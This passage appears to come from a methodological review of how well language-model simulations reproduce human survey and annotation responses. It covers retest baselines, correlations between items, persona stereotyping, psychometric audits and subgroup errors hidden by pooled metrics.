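Since people do not always repeat their answers, many researchers divide a simulator's accuracy by people's retest accuracy, which measures how well they reproduce their own answers. *Twin-2K-500* reports an average retest accuracy of 81.7% across 17 tasks. Its simulated twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of retest accuracy. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt this evaluation and found that the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, but the item-mean baseline reached 92.6%. Dividing by retest accuracy makes both numbers larger and doesn't show whether the simulator beats the baseline.

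The best-known figure of this kind comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study. An AI interviewer questioned each participant for about two hours, and GPT-4o then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own two weeks later. A revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and reports the baselines needed to interpret such a figure. The last column below shows each average divided by the retest average.

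| Prediction | Matches the participant's answer | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone gives a relative accuracy of 75% without any knowledge of the individual. Measured from this baseline instead of zero, the demographic simulation covers 5% of the distance to the retest figure, the interview simulation 50%, and the combined simulation 67%.

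These results are much better than those in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, where no language model beat the baseline. The newer model explains some of the difference, since Opus 5.5 was about four percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o. The personas also contained information more closely related to the questions. The combined simulation included each participant's answers to the other survey questions, and the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Park and colleagues had removed questions that nearly duplicated the interview, so these answers came up as participants told their life stories.

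Fine-tuning also helped an open model with 27 billion parameters, which rose from 69.0% to 75.2% when Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 62.2% when trained the same way but given only demographics. Fine-tuning can therefore preserve the information that distinguishes people, at least when the training covers the test questions.

The combined simulation was less successful on the economic games, where it did no better than predicting the average choice for every participant. Its error was 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for the average. The participants' own retest error was 0.21, so there was room to do better.

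How often people agree with their own earlier answers is a useful reference for a simulator's accuracy, but not a strict upper limit. Someone who answers "toxic" 60% of the time agrees with their own earlier answer 52% of the time, while a simulator that always says "toxic" matches 60% of their answers. The simulator does better because its answer contains no randomness. The same arithmetic applies to a divided group. Opus 5.5 was indeed more consistent than people, giving the same answer 95% of the time when Park and colleagues ran the combined simulation twice.

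Repeated answers provide a ceiling for squared correlations. In Twin-2K-500, people's deviations on the two occasions correlate at 0.612, which is also the share of variance that is stable. A perfect predictor of the stable part would therefore have a squared correlation of 0.612 with a single answer, or a correlation of √0.612 = 0.78. This is higher than the correlation between people's own two answers because the prediction has no noise of its own.

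### What an individual-level test needs

Most studies that simulate people don't test how well they predict individuals' answers. Ahn and colleagues found 52 empirical papers that apply such predictions, and only six compared them with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement measure, and a simulator can do well on that average by predicting the same answer for every participant.

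A valid test starts with a baseline computed from other people's answers to the same item. The best baseline is the most common label for error rate, the median for absolute distance, and the mean for squared error. Using the mean when scoring absolute distance makes the test slightly too easy, so the models in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, which lost to the mean, would probably have lost to the median by slightly more.

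The correlation has to run across people within each item. A correlation across items for each person mostly rewards predicting which items get high answers. Park and colleagues' economic games show how much this matters:

| | Correlation across games, for each person | Correlation across people, within each game |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation from demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 0.45 | 0.11 |
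| Participants two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The first column suggests that demographics alone produce a fairly good imitation and that richer personas make it worse. The second shows that neither simulation predicts who is generous very well, though the richer persona does slightly better.

The correlation within items also determines how useful simulated answers are as a supplement to a human survey. If the correlation is r, simulated answers can reduce the variance of an estimated average by at most r². The megastudy's average correlation of 0.197 would allow a reduction of about 4%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) examined whether twins could make up for missing participants in 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. Ahn and colleagues report that its median correlation was only 0.028, which would allow less than 0.1%.

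Researchers need repeated answers from the same annotators to tell whether a low correlation is due to simulator error. Few annotation datasets include them, but a project can ask some of its annotators to relabel a sample of items after a few weeks. Without repeated answers, a correlation of 0.2 could mean that the simulator missed most of what distinguishes people, or that the annotators would disagree with their own earlier answers nearly as much as the simulator did.

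Shuffling the personas shows whether the simulator uses information about the particular person. One reassigns each simulated person's answers to someone else in the same study and recomputes the score. When Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the megastudy, the squared correlation fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. GPT-4.1 had therefore extracted a real but weak signal about individuals from their records, which accuracy alone could not have shown.

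## Matching each item while missing correlations across items

Shuffling which persona is matched to which human ruins individual-level accuracy but leaves the joint distribution intact, because each simulated annotator keeps the same set of answers. A simulator can therefore reproduce which answers go together without accurately imitating particular people. It can also match the human label shares on every item and still get the correlations between items badly wrong.

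Suppose the same half of the human annotators flags two comments as toxic. A simulator also flags each comment half the time, but decides about each one independently.

| | Flag both | Flag only the first | Flag only the second | Flag neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Simulator | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Every distance in the earlier sections is zero on either comment alone, but the total variation distance over the four combinations is 0.5. The average of the two joint distributions is (0.375, 0.125, 0.125, 0.375), which has an entropy of 1.81 bits. The human entropy is 1 bit and the simulated entropy is 2 bits, so their average is 1.5 bits. The joint Jensen-Shannon divergence is the difference between 1.81 and 1.5, or 0.31 bits.

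*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which humans flag both comments or neither and simulated annotators flag exactly one. The joint divergence is 1 bit, its maximum, but every per-item distance is still zero. The joint distance cannot be zero while a per-item distance is positive, because adding up combinations to get one comment's shares never increases either distance.

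Missing these correlations matters more as the number of items grows. If 10% of readers flag each of ten comments, 10% flag at least one when the same readers object every time, but 65% do when the answers are independent. A platform that wrongly assumed independence could greatly overestimate how many readers its comment section upsets.

### Covariance between personas and within them

Covariance is correlation before one divides by the two standard deviations. For two yes/no items, it equals the share of people who flag both minus the product of the separate shares. It is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the humans above and 0 for the simulator. When every simulated annotator has a persona, the covariance splits exactly into two parts:

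Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | persona], E[Y | persona]) + E[Cov(X, Y | persona)]

X and Y are the answers to two items, and E stands for an average. The first part is the covariance between personas, which is positive when the personas that tend to flag one comment also tend to flag the other. The second part is the covariance within personas, which measures whether answers still vary together among annotators who share a persona.

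The same split applies to people grouped by the facts in the persona. Two women of the same age, education and party still differ in temperament and experience, and those differences affect many of their answers at once, so the second part is rarely zero for humans. It is exactly zero for a simulator that answers each item in a separate call, because only the persona connects the answers.

The first part can go wrong in the other direction, because a model that treats the persona as a stereotype exaggerates the differences between personas on every item. The table shows both errors for an invented panel with two groups of equal size. Among the humans, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second flag each comment.

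| | Shares flagging, by group | Covariance between | Covariance within | Correlation | Flag both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Separate calls, no personas | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Separate calls, accurate personas | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 29% |
| Separate calls, stereotyped personas | 95% and 5% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.81 | 45% |

All three simulators flag each comment exactly half the time overall. The one with accurate personas also matches the share in each group, but its correlation is less than half the human one. The stereotyped simulator's correlation is twice the human one. These two errors can also cancel. A simulator using separate calls would reach the human correlation of 0.40 if its group shares were about 82% and 18%, although both shares would be wrong.

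Separate calls lose less of the correlation between items when the personas are detailed. Each relevant fact added to the description moves some of the human covariance from the second part to the first, which a persona can reproduce.

### Personas that follow the party line

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured how strongly opinions on unrelated issues correlate. One of its three American surveys asked 622 people 14 questions about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The personas listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table gives each simulator's result on this survey divided by the human result. The last row gives the range between two human samples across all the comparisons.

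| | Correlation across issues | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |
| Second human sample | 0.98 to 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Qwen and Gemma answered each question separately, so their covariance within personas was zero. The excess must come entirely from differences between personas, and party accounts for much of it. Political scientists have long found that most people form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged hold consistent views across issues. In the simulated publics, almost everyone held consistent views. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst, but it answered all 14 questions in one call, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the read-out.

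Researchers often try to fix this by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story to the persona. All three lower the correlations, but largely by adding noise. If a simulator answers each item separately, then

correlation between answers = correlation between the personas' average answers × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

An item's reliability here is the share of its answer variance that lies between personas, which is also the expected correlation between two runs of the same simulation. If the personas' average answers to two items correlate at 0.8 and half the variance on each item is noise, their individual answers correlate at 0.4. That may match the human correlation, but real people don't answer this randomly. On Qwen, the reliability of the remedied simulators was 33% to 59% of the human level over ten days. Their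 answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 15% to 18% of repeats, compared with 8% for people.

Bang and colleagues therefore report correlation error and reliability together. They first adjusted each simulator's answers so that the share of each answer within each party matched a separate human sample. All the simulators then have the same per-item shares and differ only in how their answers correlate across items. The table shows results for Qwen on the same survey. "Sharpening" makes each persona favour its most likely answer more strongly, which removes noise.

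| | Correlation error | Reliability relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| With higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| With an instruction to be diverse | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| With sharpening | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Latent-predisposition personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| Second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The simulator with the higher temperature looks best on correlation error alone. Once sharpening makes the demographic personas as consistent as people, their error rises to 2.54, because noise no longer dilutes the exaggerated party differences.

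The latent-predisposition personas replace the noise with stable differences. Each persona receives a random level of political engagement, random priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and random departures from its party's line on particular issues. One persona might be a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is more conservative than other Democrats on taxes. Less engaged personas depart from their party's line more often.

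When the researchers compared all methods at 90% of human reliability, these personas had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys. On the survey in the table, their error was 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. Prompt length doesn't explain this, since adding irrelevant details such as hobbies gave an error of 2.10. With GPT-6.1 Sol, however, an alternative had a lower error than these personas after the adjustment by party (1.91 against 2.22). The method also requires someone to name the issues in advance, because a stated departure on one issue doesn't carry over to issues the persona doesn't mention. Because the departures are random, they don't help predict which Democrats are conservative on taxes.

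### Better marginals with a worse correlation pattern

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* shows that the two levels of comparison can favour different simulators. The study used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: liberals, conservatives, men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. One simulator was Phi-3 Mini, a small language model, with a persona prompt for each group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on posts from one group's Reddit forum. Both simulators answered each question 500 times per group, with every question asked in a separate call.

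Fine-tuning matched the human marginals more closely than the persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. Its average distance from the human shares was 0.198, against 0.219 for the persona prompts. The persona prompts produced too little variety, and in each group between 6 and 17 questions received the same answer in every valid response.

For the correlations, the researchers dropped 18 questions whose options have no order, leaving 175. They calculated each group's average answer to each question, then correlated every pair of questions across the ten groups. This gave 15,225 human correlations and as many simulated ones. They correlated the two lists to see whether the same pairs of questions are related in both. They also calculated the root mean square error between the lists, which depends on how strong each correlation is as well.

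| | Pattern (higher is better) | Error in size (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled across groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Two halves of the human respondents | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The persona prompts came closer than fine-tuning to the human pattern of correlations, although they did worse on the marginals. Fine-tuning had the smaller error in the size of the correlations. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, the persona prompts did better on both measures, with a pattern score of 0.240 against −0.018 and an error of 0.676 against 0.718. Both simulators are so far from the human halves that the choice between them matters little.

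The shuffled baseline helps in interpreting the size of the errors. Shuffling ten averages produces correlations with a mean of zero and a variance of 1/9. Subtracting 1/9 from the square of the baseline's error, 0.849, and taking the square root implies that a typical human correlation in this table is about 0.78 in size. A simulator that set every correlation to zero would therefore have an error of about 0.78, and the two real simulators did only moderately better.

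Correlations as high as 0.78 are common between group averages but rare between individual answers. Germans and people from the Middle East may differ on both religion and trust in strangers, which produces a strong correlation across groups even if the two are unrelated among Germans. The study measures only this covariance between groups. It couldn't have measured covariance within groups, because the 500 answers to one question aren't linked to the 500 answers to the next.

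The near-perfect agreement between the two halves of the human data also overstates how well the target is known. The halves agree so closely because there are many respondents, but each correlation is still computed from ten points, and choosing different groups would change the human correlations. The groups also overlap. A German conservative woman, for example, belongs to three of them.

Phi-3 Mini's results may also be a poor guide to how newer models would do, because the model is sensitive to layout. Reversing the order of the answer options moved its average answer by about a fifth of the scale, so the researchers reversed the options in half the calls to balance this out.

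### A psychometric audit of 37 models

Psychometrics is the study of psychological measurement, and much of it concerns how answers to related questions vary together. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied its methods to 37 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. Each model imitated the same 100 employees, using up to 11 facts about them, and answered all 68 questions in one call.

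The researchers also built simulators that contain no language model. The simplest draws each answer independently from the human shares for that question, which reproduces the marginals and nothing else. Another is a Gaussian copula, a method for joining separate distributions into a joint one:

1. Give each simulated person a hidden score for every question, drawn from a bell curve.
2. Make the hidden scores for different questions correlate by the amounts estimated from the human data.
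3. Cut the hidden scores for each question at thresholds that put the human share of people into each answer.

In the example with two groups, 50% of people flag each comment, so both thresholds are zero. If the hidden scores correlate at 0.59, 35% of simulated people flag both comments and their answers correlate at 0.40, as the humans' answers do. If the hidden scores don't correlate, 25% flag both.

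The table gives one minus the average Jensen-Shannon divergence for individual questions, the correlation between the human and simulated correlation matrices, and an overall score. The overall score also covers reliability, differences between demographic groups, and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement.

| | Single questions | Correlation pattern | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
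| Independent draws | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.444 |
| Copula fitted to all 263 people | 0.994 | 0.954 | 0.936 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.824 |
| Real answers of the 100 people | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.886 |
| MiniMax M3, the best model overall | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| MiniMax M2.7, the best on correlations | 0.833 | 0.807 | 0.809 |

If each question were scored separately, the independent draws would beat every language model, even though their answers to different questions are unrelated. The models are mediocre at matching the marginals but reproduce the correlation pattern fairly well (the median model scored 0.74).

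The pattern scores are far higher than those on the World Values Survey. The models were newer and answered all the questions together, but the task was probably also easier. The questionnaire contains groups of questions about the same thing, so a model that only recognises which questions are similar will get much of the pattern right.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė emphasise that the best model only matches a copula fitted without any answers from the 100 people it simulates. But the copula was fitted to 163 other people's answers to the same 68 questions, which the models didn't have. A new questionnaire has no such answers, so nobody could fit a copula for it. The comparison is therefore mostly relevant to researchers who already have some human data, and it gives them little reason to generate more respondents with a language model.

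A good pattern score also doesn't show that the correlations are the right size, because doubling all of them wouldn't change the score. Several other results suggest that the models' correlations were too strong. The questionnaire has 12 subscales, such as vigour and dedication, and the researchers checked whether related subscales could be told apart. Among the humans, 4 of 12 pairs (33%) were too strongly related to count as distinct, compared with an average of 67% among the models. The indirect effect of attitudes on performance was 0.42 for the median model and 0.16 for the humans. The researchers also tested seven indirect effects that were close to zero among the humans, and four of them were clearly present in the models' combined answers.

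The excess correlation probably comes from models relying too heavily on one line of the persona description, the person's rating of how relevant the changes at work were to them. The researchers had 31 models respond to "I don't like changes" 20 times for each of 30 personas. Repeated answers for the same persona had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for covariance within personas. The personas' average answers, however, correlated strongly with the relevance rating. The average correlation was −0.72, compared with −0.14 in the human data. The models apparently inferred a dislike of change from a low relevance rating. If the same rating influences the answers to many questions, those answers will correlate too strongly.

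Asking for more natural answers did not solve the problem. Telling six models to use the full scale and answer with the variability of a real person increased the spread of each simulated person's answers from 0.82 to 0.99 points, closer to the human 1.19, but the correlation-pattern score fell slightly, from 0.682 to 0.663. Showing the models three complete human questionnaires had almost no effect.

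The researchers also had five models answer the questions in 12 separate calls, one per subscale. This changed the average subscale scores, most for Llama 4 Maverick. They didn't recalculate the correlations, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the models' coherence depends on seeing all the questions at once.

### Generating whole questionnaires

A model can also answer the questions one after another, with its earlier answers in the prompt. This restores the covariance within personas, since an early answer that is unusual for the persona can influence later ones. But it may also make the answer shares on individual questions less accurate, as Huang and colleagues found. Their method, FR-LLM, learns the answer shares and the connections between questions separately.

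They fine-tune one model on single questions to predict how often each group of people chooses each answer. They fine-tune a second model on complete human questionnaires, with the questions in random order, to predict each answer from the person's background and earlier answers. The second model then generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person. They weight the candidates so that the weighted answer shares on every question match the first model's predictions, then draw the final questionnaires according to these weights.

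For the two comments, suppose the candidates flag both in 45% of cases, only the first in 10%, only the second in 15%, and neither in 30%. The shares flagging each comment are then 55% and 60%, but the first model predicts 50% for each. Reweighting to match these predictions changes the four percentages to 37.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 37.5%, in the same order. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two answers are linked, is 9 both before reweighting, (0.45 × 0.30)/(0.10 × 0.15), and after, (0.375 × 0.375)/(0.125 × 0.125). The method changes how often each questionnaire appears but not its answers, so the second model generated every combination that remains.

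The table shows results for Qwen3.5 9B on 12 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey. The model's training data included other questions from the same survey, but not these. The questions come in pairs that measure the same value, and the joint divergence compares the distributions of answers to each pair. The last column gives the average error in Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to related questions correlate.

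| | Divergence, single questions | Joint divergence | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.507 |
| Fine-tuned on single questions | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| Fine-tuned to answer in a fixed sequence | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| FR-LLM | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |
| Two samples of humans | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

Fine-tuning on single questions reduced the divergence by two-thirds but still left a large error in alpha. Answering in sequence reduced the error in alpha but left the divergence high. FR-LLM kept most of both advantages. In all 12 combinations of survey, model and type of new data, it had the lowest joint divergence and the lowest error in alpha.

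The first two columns aren't directly comparable. On the same data, a joint divergence can't be smaller than the divergence on one of its questions, yet FR-LLM's joint divergence is smaller. This is probably because the single-question figures are averages over many narrow groups defined by country, gender and age, where chance differences are larger.

Most of the improvement in alpha comes from the second model. Its candidates alone had an error of 0.076. The reweighting barely changed that error but lowered the joint divergence from 0.028 to about 0.022.

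The method's second model learns from people who answered all the questions, and annotation projects seldom have such data. The main experiment used 28,268 of these people. With only 1,000, the error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for fine-tuning on single questions, so a much smaller group may be enough to learn the correlations between questions.

Huang and colleagues also tested a decision that depends on two answers from the same person. They used simulated shoppers' purchase frequency and spending limits to choose a price and a stock level, then used 97 real shoppers' answers to calculate the profit. FR-LLM's simulated answers led to the highest profit, but the lead over the model that answers in a fixed sequence was too small to rule out chance.

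### Choosing a test

The tests in these studies respond to different errors.

| Test | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two correlation matrices | The wrong items going together | Correlations that are all too strong or too weak |
| Root mean square error between the matrices | Correlations of the wrong size | Links that don't follow a straight line |
| Joint distance on pairs of items | Any kind of link, including between unordered labels | Whether the shares or the links are wrong |
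| Cronbach's alpha | Answers that are too consistent or too inconsistent overall | Which items go together |
| Factor structure | Items that belong to the wrong group | Correlations of the wrong size |

All of them need people who labelled the same items, and random assignment makes such people rare. In Meister and colleagues' book study, random assignment would leave only about four of the 346 people rating any given pair of books. For testing correlations, it would be better to have 100 people label the same 30 items than to spread the same number of labels over many more items.

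A sample of 100 people gives a weak correlation only to within about 0.1, and two human samples of that size typically differ by about 0.14 on each pair of items. The human reference therefore has to use the same number of people as the simulation. In the psychometric audit, 53 held-out employees scored only 0.762 when their correlation pattern was compared with that of the rest of the sample. Several models scored higher, but with 100 simulated people, so their scores don't show that they are more human-like than the employees.

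Small samples inflate average absolute correlations, as they do distances. Bang and colleagues included a simulator that draws each answer independently from the overall human shares. Its true correlations are all zero, but with about 155 people per sample, its average absolute correlation across issues was 0.37 times the human average.

Joint distances need still more data because the number of label combinations grows quickly with the number of items. Two items with four labels each have 16 combinations. By the approximation in the section on sampling error, two panels of 100 people from the same population have an expected Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.054 bits on such a pair, compared with 0.011 bits on one item. Three items have 64 combinations, and no realistic sample could cover the combinations in a 68-item questionnaire. Joint distances are practical only for pairs or small sets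 of items. They also mix errors in the label shares with errors in the links between items, so they are easiest to interpret next to the per-item distances.

Cronbach's alpha needs less data because it uses only totals. For r items,

α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of each person's total)

If the same people flag many comments, totals vary more between people and alpha rises. In the two-group example, alpha is 0.57 for the humans, 0 for the simulator without personas, 0.28 with accurate personas and 0.90 with stereotyped ones. A simulator should match the human alpha, even though survey researchers usually want a high one. In the audit, the models' alpha was higher than the human alpha in 79% of the comparisons by model and subscale.

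Alpha makes sense only for items that measure the same thing in the same direction. An annotator who is strict about insults to conservatives may be lenient about insults to liberals, so in a mixed set of comments, negative correlations between the two kinds of insult could cancel out positive correlations within each kind.

Factor analysis explains the correlations between items with a few underlying traits, and gives each item a loading that shows how strongly it reflects each trait. Tucker's φ compares the human and simulated loadings, and equals 1 when the two sets are proportional. By convention, values above 0.85 indicate a fair match, but this threshold can mislead. On the questions about engagement at work, the models averaged 0.859. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė shuffled the question labels, which destroys any real match, the average was still 0.764, and 10 of the 37 models did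 no better than chance. On the questions about job performance, the models averaged only 0.828, but the match was real, because shuffling reduced the average to 0.365.

Some simulators' answers vary too little for any of these tests. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same answer to "I don't like changes" in 552 of 560 draws. That question's correlations with others therefore depend on the remaining eight answers, and they would be undefined if all 560 were the same. The audit counted pairs of subscales with undefined correlations as distinct, which made the models with the least varied answers look better on that test.

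A classifier trained to tell human questionnaires from simulated ones could in principle detect any of these errors. In the audit, two types of classifier separated every language model's answers from the human ones almost perfectly, with a median score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They scored only 0.68 when separating the independent draws from the human answers, although the draws have no correlations. One of the two, logistic regression, adds up evidence from each answer separately, so a simulator that gets the share of each answer right can pass its test without reproducing any correlations.

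## Overall agreement that hides errors on particular groups

Suppose a panel has two equal-sized groups of annotators. In the first group, 80% flag a comment as toxic, and in the second, 20% do, so 50% of the panel flags it. A simulator that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second also gets 50% overall. Any distance between the pooled label distributions is then zero, although the simulator is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

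Overall agreement can also hide a large error on a group because the group is small. Suppose a minority of 10% flags the comment 80% of the time, and the majority flags it 30% of the time. The overall share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%. A simulator that predicts 30% for both groups has a total variation distance of only 0.05 overall, but 0.50 for the minority.

### The pooling inequality

In both examples, the overall distance is no larger than the average of the group distances, weighted by group size. It is 0 against 0.60 in the first example and 0.05 against 0.05 in the second. The same is true of any panel if D is total variation distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance:

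D(all humans, all simulated) ≤ Σ w × D(humans in group, simulated in group)

The sum runs over the groups, and w is each group's share of the panel. For total variation, the pooled error on a label is the weighted sum of the groups' errors, so positive and negative errors cancel. Errors in cumulative shares cancel in the same way for Wasserstein distance. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much information a label gives about whether a human or a simulated annotator produced it. Knowing the annotator's group as well can't reduce that information on average, and the average with the group known is the weighted mean of the group divergences, so the pooled divergence can't exceed that mean.

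The inequality requires each group to make up the same share of the simulated annotators as of the human annotators. If 70% of the simulated annotators in the first example belonged to the group that objects more, 62% would flag the comment even if the simulator were right about both groups. The inequality can also fail for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. Suppose no human flags a comment, and a simulator is right about the majority but predicts that everyone in the 10% minority will flag it. The pooled divergence is 0.052 bits, below the group average of 0.1, but the pooled distance is 0.228, above the group average of 0.1.

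A low pooled distance therefore doesn't guarantee a low distance for any group, and at least one group's distance is always equal to or higher than the pooled distance. Splitting groups further never lowers the average group distance. If every annotator is a separate group with one label, the average total variation distance equals the individual error rate. For any other grouping, the average lies between the pooled distance and that error rate.

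*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports results for a fine-tuned simulator of 1,392 survey respondents. The simulator did worse on each political group than on the whole sample. Its earth mover's distance was 0.17 overall, but 0.27 for conservatives, 0.22 for independents and 0.31 for liberals, a weighted average of 0.25. Splitting the same people by gender or age gives an average of only 0.18, so the errors hidden by the overall score are mostly related to politics.

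### Measuring errors on groups

The simplest remedy is to report the distance for each group. The worst-group distance is the largest of these and gives a small group the same importance as a large one. The signed error is the simulated share minus the human share (or, for ratings, the simulated mean minus the human mean), so it shows whether the simulator makes a group too severe or too lenient. The gap error is the simulated gap between two groups minus the human gap, which equals the difference between their signed errors.

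The table shows these measures for the panel whose groups flag the comment 80% and 20% of the time. Signed errors and gap errors are in percentage points.

| Simulator | Shares flagging | Pooled distance | Worst-group distance | Signed errors | Gap error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the groups | 20% and 80% | 0 | 0.60 | −60 and +60 | −120 |
| Ignores the groups | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.30 | −30 and +30 | −60 |
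| Exaggerates the difference | 95% and 5% | 0 | 0.15 | +15 and −15 | +30 |
| Is too severe for both | 95% and 35% | 0.15 | 0.15 | +15 and +15 | 0 |

The last two simulators have the same worst-group distance, but the signed errors and the gap error show that one exaggerates the difference between the groups while the other is too severe for both. A gap error of zero doesn't mean that the simulator is right about either group, as the last row shows.

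Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, found both kinds of failure in current models. They compared adults aged 18 to 34 with adults aged 65 or older in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, using three survey questions that add up to a loneliness score from 3 to 9. In all four countries the younger adults were lonelier, by 0.89 to 1.30 points. The models either answered as one person of a given age and country, 50 times for each of three prompt wordings, or stated the distribution of scores for the whole group. These are the average scores for Italy:

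| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65+ | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.09 | 4.19 | −0.89 |
| Mistral Small 4, individual answers | 4.80 | 6.03 | +1.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, individual answers | 5.33 | 5.98 | +0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, individual answers | 4.27 | 3.41 | −0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stated distribution | 4.95 | 4.10 | −0.85 |

Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra reversed the age gap because they portrayed older people as far lonelier than they are. This fits a common stereotype about old age, although the experiment can't show that the stereotype caused the error. DeepSeek's gap was almost exactly right, but it portrayed both groups as about 0.8 points less lonely than they are. GPT-5.6 Terra got both the levels and the gap nearly right when it stated the distribution, so the model contained the relevant information, but its answers as an individual didn't reflect it.

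The study also provides a baseline, which is half the gap between the human groups. A simulator that makes the same prediction for both groups can't have a lower average error than this, because moving the prediction closer to one group moves it away from the other. A simulator that uses age well should have a lower error. The individual answers had an error below the baseline in only one of 12 combinations of model and country, while the stated distributions did in 11.

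To compare many groups, da Silva and colleagues measure the distance between each pair of groups, once in the human data and once in the simulated data, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The median correlation across their 164 combinations of model version, question and read-out was only 0.06. Most of the unmodified models made the groups too similar. Nine of 52 combinations made them too different, but only one of the nine had a correlation above 0.1, so the extra differences were mostly between the wrong groups. However, the human distances are noisy because the groups are small. They averaged 39 respondents on the question about happiness, so even a good simulator would have a correlation well below 1.

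This correlation can also be perfect even when a simulator reverses the order of the groups. In an invented example, da Silva and colleagues use three groups whose average opinions are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale of 0 to 10. A simulator that swapped the groups at 4 and 6 would leave every pairwise distance unchanged and get a perfect correlation. Their overall fidelity score, which also accounts for accuracy and the amount of variation between groups, would be about 0.95 out of 1. The mistake is visible in the signed errors for the two swapped groups, which are +2 and −2.

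### Small and intersecting groups

Small human samples inflate distances, so small groups look badly simulated even when they are not. The worst-group distance is inflated most because taking the maximum tends to select a group with a large sampling error. Suppose a population splits evenly on a comment and a simulator correctly predicts 50%. Its total variation distance from a group of ten annotators averages 0.12, but with 20 such groups its worst-group distance averages 0.33. It is better to average each group's distance over items before taking the maximum, and to compare the result with the distance between two human samples of the same size.

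Signed errors don't have this bias. Chance makes a group's human share too high on some items and too low on others, so the errors tend to cancel in the average. This makes the average signed error a good measure for small groups, but real errors in opposite directions on different items cancel too. Also, if the same few people label every item, one unusually severe person shifts the average.

Gaps are harder to estimate than single shares because they combine the sampling error of two groups. In the loneliness study, the 95% confidence interval for Poland's gap ran from −1.63 to −0.57, based on 219 younger and 98 older respondents. Estimates also depended on the sample, with France's gap at −1.00 in the randomly recruited main sample but −0.52 in an online panel.

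Checking one attribute at a time can miss errors on combinations of attributes. Suppose 80% of young women and older men flag a comment, 20% of older women and young men flag it, and all four groups are equally large. A simulator that predicts 50% for every group matches the overall rates for women, men, young people and older people, but is off by 30 percentage points for every combination of age and gender.

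Testing all the combinations quickly becomes impractical. Two genders, four age bands, four ethnic groups and three levels of education make 96 combinations, so a panel of 100 annotators would have about one person in each on average. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of the demographic details researchers give to simulated respondents, covers only the group differences that the survey data can support. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out many comparisons involving small and intersecting groups. Researchers who care about a particular combination usually have to recruit more people from it.

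### Is the "average" opinion consistent with the groups?

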